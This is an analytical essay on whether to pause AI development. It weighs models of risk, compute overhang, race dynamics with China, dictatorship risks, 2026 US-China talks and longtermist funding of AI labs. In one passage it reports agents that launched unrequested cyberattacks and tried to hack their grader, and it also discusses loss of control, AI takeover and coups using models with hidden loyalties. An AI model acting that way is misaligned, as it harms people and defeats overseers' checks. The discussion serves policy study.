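A pause might also increase the danger from AI itself. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it.
- Development may move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, to secret programmes, or to the military if the rules exempt national security.
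- Badly designed rules may produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work.
- Warnings that nobody heeds may discredit the people who gave them if no disaster follows.
- A recession may make people see politics as a fight over limited resources.
- Some campaigners may turn violent, and AI companies may close ranks against researchers who worry about risk.
- A temporary pause may turn into a permanent ban.
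- The world may spend longer exposed to existing dangers that better AI could have reduced.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these, and he adds that campaigns for a pause can also do good, for instance by attracting money to safety research. Several of his points are reasons to design or time a pause well rather than to avoid one. The worry about ignored warnings has been roughly tested. Companies didn't stop after the 2023 open letter, and no AI catastrophe followed, yet by autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower progress.

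The danger that development will move elsewhere is more serious, and it limits how long one country can pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. To pause for longer, the leading country would need the rival's agreement or would have to accept losing its lead.

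Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also models how a pause would affect the risk from AI. He considers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that other estimates of the risk are much lower. In his model, half of the risk comes from running powerful models month after month (state risk) and half comes from each step up to a stronger model (transition risk).

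| What the company does | Safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Goes at full speed | Works as expected | 75% |
| Pauses for a year at the start to work on safety, then follows its original schedule | Works as expected | 15% |
| Pauses for a year at the start, then resumes with all the computing power it has gained | Achieves nothing | 70% |
| Slows down, so that the period takes 30 months | Achieves nothing | 80% |
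| Does its research with AI models 21 months old | Achieves nothing | 92% |

The last two rows support the advocates of speed. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds months spent with dangerous systems. But if safety research works as well as Gan assumes, a year's pause removes most of the danger. He stresses that nobody has measured how well it works, and that his figures show what the forecasters' judgments imply rather than what will happen.

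The benefit of a pause also depends on its timing. In Gan's model, a pause that moves researchers' computing power to safety is no longer worthwhile after about 17 months, because by then the company is already running very dangerous systems and little development remains to be made safer. This is in tension with Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first and pause late, so that safety researchers can study the finished system. Gan tests a version of that idea in which the strongest models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn at the beginning is no longer useful by the end. In that version, the best time to pause moves from the start to about nine months in, but waiting that long lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing immediately.

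### Stored-up computing power

The most technical item on Bostrom's list is the overhang. If companies stop training stronger AI but keep buying chips, they will have far more computing power when the pause ends. Progress could then come in a sudden leap, giving society no chance to adjust to the stages in between. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds the same assumption into a model of AI agreements, so a company that pauses reaches every later level of capability with more computing power than it would have had without the pause.

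Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After a year's pause, a company would have four times as much, which in his model would double the speed of its research.

Faster progress after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous, though. In the third row of the table, the company learns nothing during its year-long pause, but the risk still falls by almost five percentage points. The company waits while its AI is fairly weak, then uses the extra computing power to get through the dangerous levels more quickly. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about spending less time at each level, and here it supports a pause. The same pause would raise the risk if it started after about month 13.

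Gan's result assumes that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how quickly the company takes it (ζ = 1). If rushed steps are more dangerous, the overhang could make a pause harmful, as Bostrom fears. It seems quite likely that rushed steps are more dangerous in AI, since people need time to test each model before they build the next, but nobody has measured this.

A government could also prevent the leap by keeping some limits in place after the pause. Gan calculates that a company that started a year late could follow its original schedule by using an eighth of its computing power for research instead of half. It could use the rest for safety work or to serve its customers.

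The overhang argument also partly conflicts with another common objection to pausing, that investors would lose confidence and progress would be hard to restart. If investors stopped paying for new chips, much less computing power would have built up by the end of the pause. A pause might cause one of these problems or a mild form of each, but it is unlikely to cause both in full.

Better algorithms are harder to control than chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 59,000 during a ten-year pause that didn't restrict research on algorithms. At the highest rate, the same reduction would take less than three years. Eventually someone might be able to train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics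 card, in which case governments could no longer enforce a pause by monitoring large data centres.

This is a strong objection to a long pause that restricts only the largest training runs. It is weaker against a pause of a year or two, unless progress is near the top of that range. Governments could slow the decline by also restricting research on algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. But they would then have to police what scientists study and publish, and a body with the power to do that worldwide could itself become a danger.

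## Does the danger of permanent dictatorship count for speed or against it?

A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. Two arguments for faster AI start from this danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that democracies have to build superintelligence first, because a hostile state might otherwise build it and make its own rule permanent. The investor Peter Thiel fears that a global authority strong enough to stop dangerous technology would itself become such a dictatorship.

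### A regime without an end

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but gets stuck in a terrible form. Nearly everyone in a dystopia may want to change it but be unable to organise the change, or people may want the world they have but be wrong about its value. A permanent dictatorship falls between these cases, because a small group wants it and forces it on everyone else.

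A permanent dictatorship fits Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe because it would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. If it left people with a tenth of what they could have had, the loss would be nine-tenths as large as the loss from extinction. If most lives under it were miserable, it would be worse than extinction.

Totalitarianism is an existential risk only if it is permanent. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the deaths caused by totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century at over 100 million, but humanity kept its future because those regimes fell or softened. The economist Bryan Caplan studied why in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. He wrote on Econlib in 2005 that the best thing one can say about such regimes is that the main ones didn't last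 very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes weaken when their founders die and when their people can see freer, richer countries abroad. The second of these would not weaken a world government, because there would be no other countries to see.

In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. In the chapter, he raises this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one and lowers it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. He admits these are guesses, but the gap between 25% and 0.1% matters for Thiel's argument.

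The forum post *Stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem a little below the most urgent ones because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. Superintelligence could make both steps easier.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Aschenbrenner (2024), who also co-wrote the economic model of growth and risk, made the argument in his series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could produce an advantage of that size within a year or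 two, perhaps enough to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

A dictator with that advantage could also keep it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, but robots would obey perfectly. AI could check every citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Aschenbrenner says he fears this partly because he doesn't know what the right values are, and a locked-in regime could never correct its mistakes.

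He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that Cold War arms control worked because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. An AI treaty would lack that safeguard if a lead of a few months is decisive, because a side could win by cheating.

However, he doesn't conclude that everyone should hurry as much as possible. He wants the democracies to have a lead of about two years so that they can use part of it for safety, for example by stopping for six months during the most dangerous period. Once they are clearly winning, they would offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting limits on the technology.

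A lead also depends on how fast the rival moves. Aschenbrenner warned that American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal their algorithms or finished models. As long as that is true, faster American research speeds up both countries. Better security and controls on chip exports would lengthen the lead without making anyone's AI arrive sooner.

### How his forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *Lawfare* that his claims rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The forecast now looks good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI.

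Aschenbrenner's predictions about China have had mixed results. He expected it to become a serious competitor, and by January 2026 Amodei ranked it second only to the United States. But Aschenbrenner also thought China's existing chip technology would be good enough. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that China's best AI chips are much less capable than America's and are falling further behind, largely because of export controls. It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government would be running its own project by 2027 or 2028, but private companies still build the leading models.

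Correctly predicting when superintelligence will arrive doesn't settle what to do. If it is close, both the danger of losing the race and the danger of building something nobody can control are close.

### What officials and companies make of it

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quoted him but urged the government to discuss the pace of AI with China.

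Anthropic shares the premise but has mostly used it to argue for restricting access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI.

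Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that people who say China would jump ahead if America slowed down are "absolutely correct". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But in both of his 2026 essays he says that development has to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and that America has that time if chip controls hold. Bessent also fears a Chinese victory, but he treats that fear as a reason not to slow down.

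### When is racing worth the risk?

The race argument compares two ways of losing the future. If *x* is the chance that AI escapes human control and destroys the future's value, *D* is the chance that whoever does control it sets up a permanent dictatorship, and such a dictatorship loses 90% of the future's value, then the share we can expect to keep is

(1 − *x*)(1 − 0.9*D*).

The size of the cosmos cancels out here too.

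Suppose that if the democracies go carefully, *x* is 20% and they have a 60% chance of finishing first. Racing raises that chance to 80% but also raises *x*. The table shows how high *x* can go before racing does more harm than good.

| Chance that the rival, if it wins, sets up a permanent dictatorship | Chance that the democracies' winner does | Highest AI risk at which racing still pays |
|---|---|---|
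| 100% | 0% | 38% |
| 50% | 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 30% | 24% |
| 25% | 5% | 23% |
| 25% | 25% | 20% |

Even if a rival's victory made permanent dictatorship certain and a democratic victory ruled it out, racing would be a mistake if it added more than about 18 percentage points to the AI risk. With the figures in the second row, an increase of seven points would be enough to make racing a mistake. A careless rival would strengthen the case for racing only slightly. If the rival's AI had a 40% chance of escaping control, the democracies could accept a risk of about 31% from their own.

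Aschenbrenner himself gives strong reasons to think that racing adds that much risk. He writes that a lead of only two months would leave "no margin at all for safety", and that the difference between two months and two years could easily decide the outcome. In Gan's model, pausing for a year to do safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if the research succeeds. It's hard to accept these claims and still think the speed of the race hardly affects the risk.

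The leading country also has to stay in control of the AI it builds, or winning the race won't protect anyone's freedom. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Amodei's September essay describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

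### The winner might be the dictator

Aschenbrenner expects anyone with superintelligence to find it hard to resist crushing opposition. That applies to presidents and chief executives as well as to the Chinese Communist Party. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and then named AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk.

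A coup has always needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove that protection, in democracies too. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to one person, a company's leaders could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys, or a few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves. The report's proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

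None of these remedies requires a long pause, but they must be in place before AI systems become powerful enough for a coup. Racing leaves less time to do that. It also gives governments a reason to concentrate AI development in one secret project, where a coup would be easier to prepare.

The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. This is a fair warning against treating China's politics as proof that it plans to conquer the world. A permanent dictatorship in one country would still be a disaster for the people there, but humanity as a whole would keep much more of its potential than under a global one. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese government intends, but he relies on the record of similar regimes and thinks the stakes are too high to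 rely on luck.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, set out his argument in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* and in four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. His argument concerns the Antichrist, in Christian tradition a tyrant who rules the world shortly before its end. Thiel found no convincing explanation in older books of how anyone could gain so much power. His explanation is that the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon, and people frightened of nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI would hand over power to whoever promised "peace and safety". According to *The Washington Post*, which obtained recordings of the lectures, Thiel named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

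Thiel's argument can be made without theology, as Caplan did in 2008 when he warned that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for something worse. The forum post *Singleton* predicts that a world government would reduce most large risks, but adds that a stable tyrannical one would itself be an existential risk. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that nobody could escape a world government's policies by moving abroad. Writers who worry about existential risk have therefore discussed the danger Thiel describes for years, some of them in the same books as asteroids and plagues.

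Thiel accepts that technology could destroy civilisation, but he thinks people talk too little about the opposite danger, a totalitarian world state that halts progress. Douthat asked whether the Antichrist might be glad to use the tools that Thiel's own companies were building. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was doing that, which is a poor answer. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, AI would let a tyrant stop worrying about disloyal soldiers, so a plan to avoid tyranny by building AI faster needs some account of who will control it.

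### Surveillance against catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom comes closest to proposing what Thiel fears. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, and humanity has never drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from sand in a microwave oven. With billions of people in the world, somebody would have used one.

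He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, such a ball will eventually come out and will almost certainly devastate a civilisation with today's weak policing and divided governments. To survive some black balls, countries might need to watch everyone all the time. He imagines each person wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI and human officers look for anyone building a weapon.

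In a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Bostrom calls protection against such inventions "a considerable reason" in favour of surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. He doesn't say governments should adopt these measures now, and he goes on to discuss their dangers, including that surveillance could help a despot stay in power for ever. Thiel and Bostrom are weighing the same two disasters, but Bostrom's conclusion depends on how likely each one is, whereas a listener can't tell from Thiel's warning when a danger is bad enough to justify a global rule.

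Caplan guesses that a single world government would bring a 25% chance of permanent dictatorship. If such a dictatorship would lose 90% of the future, a world government would have to cut other existential risks by more than 22 percentage points to be worth creating. Caplan puts the chance at 0.1% if countries stay independent, so a treaty between them would be worth having if it cut other risks by a tenth of a point. On these rough numbers, Thiel's argument is a strong objection to a world state but a weak one to a treaty.

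Faster progress doesn't avoid the problem either. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns what happens if technological development continues. On his account, a world that speeds up will sooner invent a technology that by default destroys civilisation (a "black ball"), and frightened people will then demand surveillance sooner too. Speed would help only if defences arrived before the weapons did.

### Limits without a world state

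Countries already accept inspections without a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has no army, checks nuclear material in more than 170 countries. But it failed to stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and built a bomb. The world survived that, but one uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal everywhere, so a treaty on AI would have to work better.

Training the strongest AI models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide from inspectors. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) recommends faster work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other. It also recommends extending America's lead, to allow more time to manage the risks and to strengthen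 the country's negotiating position.

Verification is also the best reply to Aschenbrenner's fear that a country could break a treaty and win before anyone reacted. If inspectors could detect a forbidden training run months before it finished, the other side could restart its own work, and the cheater would gain much less. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could do this reliably between hostile powers. But Aschenbrenner's own plan would need verification too, because it ends with China accepting limits on AI once it has lost the race. Waiting for that moment would itself be dangerous because, as he notes, the side falling behind would have a big incentive to attack its rival's computing clusters before it was too late.

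Thiel's argument is much stronger against a pause of decades than against one of a year or two. Because algorithms keep improving, enforcing a long pause would eventually mean monitoring private computers and scientific research everywhere, which is close to Bostrom's freedom tags. During a short pause, governments could probably leave ordinary people alone and concentrate on a few large companies and chip factories.

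### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

At first, the U.S. and Chinese governments each treated calls to slow down as a trick to help the other, though they can't both be right about who would gain from the same slowdown. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help America.

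Less than three weeks after Bessent said that China wouldn't pause, Xi visited Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese government's text is almost identical but uses "AI". Neither passage, as ChinaTechNews quotes them, mentions a slower pace, a limit on training or inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

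Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but gives no details. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

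The written Chinese account is vaguer and doesn't mention military decisions. In the version from the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump calls for cooperation on super intelligence. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

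| Subject | In writing from both governments | In spoken or reported accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | Yes, September | |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes, September | |
| "Minimum guardrails" | | Yes, November |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions | | Yes, November |

The talks weaken the claim that China would never discuss the dangers of AI, since Xi raised them himself. They don't show that either country would accept a verified limit, because neither has publicly offered one. Aschenbrenner's prediction that a real treaty is out of reach therefore remains untested.

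Cold War talks produced some agreements much sooner than others. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most kinds of nuclear test that August, but they didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect this to strain the new goodwill. Chip controls protect the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that American talk of slowing down is meant to keep China behind.

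## Did longtermist writing invite these readings?

Longtermist writing partly invited these readings. Longtermists described advanced AI as the way to reach an immense future, and some of them helped found and fund the laboratories now racing to build it. But their best-known arguments put safety ahead of speed, and most voters in a small poll of effective altruists wanted AI development paused or stopped. The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the disagreement over pace matters much less than what the two sides have in common.

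### A "family dispute"

In *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argues that accelerationism and effective altruism are closely related. Truthdig published the article soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within a week. On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres places the two about an inch apart. Both are about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and the exploitation of workers. Torres calls the quarrel between accelerationists and effective altruists a "family dispute".

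The evidence is largely pairs of quotations. One pair concerns the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use.

| Subject | Longtermists | Verdon and e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Size | MacAskill: if people are well-off enough, a civilisation "twice as large is twice as good" | Favours "pro-population growth policies" |
| Stagnation | MacAskill: it "could increase the risks of extinction and permanent collapse" | "Stagnation is far more dangerous than growth" |
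| Energy | Ord adds a level to the Kardashev scale for using the energy of the whole universe | Civilisation should climb "the Kardashev gradient" |
| Our successors | Ord: keeping humanity as it is for ever may "squander our legacy" | Future life may be entirely technological |

Some of these pairs are stronger evidence than others. Ord's appendix only describes how much energy a civilisation could command, and Torres adds the claim that leading longtermists would want humanity to command it. MacAskill's worry about stagnation is better evidence. In *What We Owe the Future*, he suggests that AGI could take over the work of human researchers if the population declines. A reader who stopped there would have a longtermist reason to want AGI soon.

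Torres also reports that longtermists want to hold back AI's capabilities until safety research catches up. Accelerationists don't, mainly because they think the danger is negligible. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero".

That estimate alone is enough to reverse the policy. If AI posed no existential risk, the only loss left to avoid would be the loss from delay, and Bostrom's 2003 argument would support faster development.

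Torres recalls in Truthdig that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began with the mission "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban. His colleague Rob Bensinger joked that "doomer" is already the word for someone who is e/acc about everything except a few catastrophic technologies.

Torres is right that the two movements want much the same future, but people who want the same future can still disagree about whether a particular way of reaching it is safe. Torres's deeper objection is to that future itself, and Torres ends the essay by calling both movements equally dangerous in their own ways. This is a criticism of Bostrom's premises, and it doesn't show that advocates of speed have drawn the right conclusion from them.

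Critics of longtermism can report that conclusion accurately. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, Crary (2026) describes the 2003 paper as a utilitarian case for making it our top moral priority to reduce risks to space settlement.

### Seven ideologies under one label

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a broader charge in their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", arguing that a group of ideologies drives the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

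They trace all seven ideologies back to the eugenics movement by way of transhumanism, the project of using technology to transform human beings. They also find that the ideologies have overlapping membership, rich funders, discriminatory attitudes and a shared belief that AGI will bring either utopia or doom. They accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views.

The most useful part of their paper explains how warnings about AI can speed up its development. The promise of utopia gives people a reason to build AGI, and the threat of extinction gives them a reason to make sure the right people build it first. *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's digest of the paper, says apocalypse becomes "the reason only the 'right' people can be trusted with the work".

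The TESCREAL label is less useful here. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether it is informative. It doesn't predict someone's views on the speed of AI development, since Gebru and Torres apply it to Yudkowsky, who wants a ban, and also connect it with Andreessen, who likens delay to murder. An idea's roots in eugenics also don't settle whether a ten-year pause would make AI safer.

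Gebru and Torres oppose pursuing AGI at any speed. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined job to test it against, and they want developers to build systems for specific purposes instead. Someone who accepts their argument will think Bostrom's advice to develop superintelligence carefully is misguided too.

### What do longtermists think about slowing AI?

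The organiser of *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* asked readers of the EA Forum to place themselves on a 21-point scale, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. There were 39 votes:

- 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI.
- 26% wanted some form of pause now.
- 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened, such as a major disaster or mass unemployment.
- 31% wanted some other regulation.
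- 5% were neutral.
- 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safer American laboratory.

About 60% therefore favoured some kind of halt, now or later, while the 5% was two people. The organiser warns that the sample is tiny and may be badly biased. Many effective altruists care mainly about poverty or animals, so the poll is only a rough guide to what longtermists think. In a version on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, the most popular option was to pause now if the whole world did so.

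The EA Forum poll also asked what people may do themselves, and the 27 answers were much less strict. Between 67% and 74% thought it was acceptable to work in an AI laboratory. About half of those accepted work on making AI more capable, and the rest accepted only safety work. About a quarter thought it was wrong to invest in AI companies. The organiser suggests the wording may explain some of the difference, because this question asked what is permissible and the other asked what would be best.

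Specialists also disagree about tactics. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts what mistakes their movement had made and found no consensus. Common answers included encouraging a race by supporting the leading AGI companies, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause.

### Who paid for the laboratories?

People who feared AI were among the early backers of three leading laboratories. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, was at first sceptical of the danger. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he changed his mind after talking with Yudkowsky for four hours at an airport restaurant in 2009. He then became an early investor in DeepMind and joined its board. He said his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care".

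Thiel and Musk also backed DeepMind early on. Globaia reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's investment at Thiel's mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in superintelligent machines.

Open Philanthropy (2017) explains the reasoning most clearly. The grant-maker, which is close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

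It reasoned that the few companies at the front of AI would be essential to reducing the risk. They could give safety researchers somewhere to work, make the subject respectable and shape policy if transformative AI arrived soon. In that case, it thought, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. But the support was general, and OpenAI spent most of its effort on advancing the state of the art.

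Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company.

In 2021 the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety, according to Semafor. They reasoned that if powerful AI was coming anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Companies owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist and later imprisoned for fraud, added $500 million the following year.

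Tallinn had doubts at the time. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race.

Bostrom's ranking helps explain why people who feared AI funded its development. If reducing existential risk is the top priority, and a handful of companies will decide how risky AI is, then influence inside those companies looks extremely valuable. These donors took the safety part of the argument seriously, and may have accelerated AI by acting on it.

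### Did they make AI faster or safer?

The argument that longtermists sped up AI development starts with reputation. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the endorsement as a safety project was more valuable to OpenAI than the money.

The technical work probably mattered more. Semafor reports that Amodei was a key figure in advancing the language models that became ChatGPT. In 2020 he and his colleagues also published research, which rivals could read, showing how predictably such models improve with more data and computing power. By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that the laboratories he had funded didn't sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he wanted governments to limit the computing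 power used for training.

Defenders reply that the money would have come from somewhere else. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that Musk, Thiel, Altman and others had pledged, though not necessarily paid, to OpenAI. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without it. According to this defender, Altman offered the board seat as a friendly invitation, and Karnofsky used it to make the other leaders spend time on safety and governance. Tallinn has similarly argued that Anthropic's founders could have turned to ordinary venture capitalists. He adds that he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on safety.

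If the money was too small to speed OpenAI up, as this defence holds, it was probably also too small to buy much control, and the donors had to rely on persuasion. The events of 2023 suggest that even formal control was weak. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within a week, and three of the directors who had opposed him lost their seats.

The evidence on Anthropic is more favourable. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but held it back to deal with safety concerns. He considered the company far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but still wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

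In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A warning from a leading developer is harder to dismiss than one from a charity. However, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Each additional competitor, including Anthropic, makes that requirement harder to meet.

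By September, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, was saying that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same article quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who warned that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

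No one can know how AI would have developed without these donors and founders, but a rough calculation shows how much they needed to reduce the risk to offset any speedup they caused. Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Two more years of research would cut the risk to 16.2%. If longtermists brought AI forward by two years, their presence in the laboratories had to lower the risk by about four percentage points to make up for the lost research time. Better safety methods might have achieved that, but a more intense race could also have added several points of risk.

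### Counting costs and benefits over the same span

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected in June 2026 to counting benefits over millions of years without counting downsides over the same period. His objection applies most obviously to advocates of speed, but it is fair to hold calls for caution to the same standard.

If AI would otherwise have prevented every death during a ten-year pause, an assumption generous to the case for speed, the pause would result in about 620 million deaths. Bostrom's most cautious estimate for the long-term future is 10¹⁶ lives on Earth over a billion years. Losing ten of those years would mean at most another 100 million lives lost.

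| Who counts | Price of a ten-year pause, in lives | Loss from extinction, in lives | Cut in risk that justifies the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, on both sides | 620 million | 8 billion | About 8 percentage points |
| Everyone who might live on Earth, on both sides | 720 million | 10¹⁶ | About 0.000007 percentage points |
| Future settlers of space for the pause, people alive now for extinction | Over ten trillion for every second | 8 billion | No cut is large enough |
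| Nobody for the pause, everyone on Earth for extinction | 0 | 10¹⁶ | Any cut at all |

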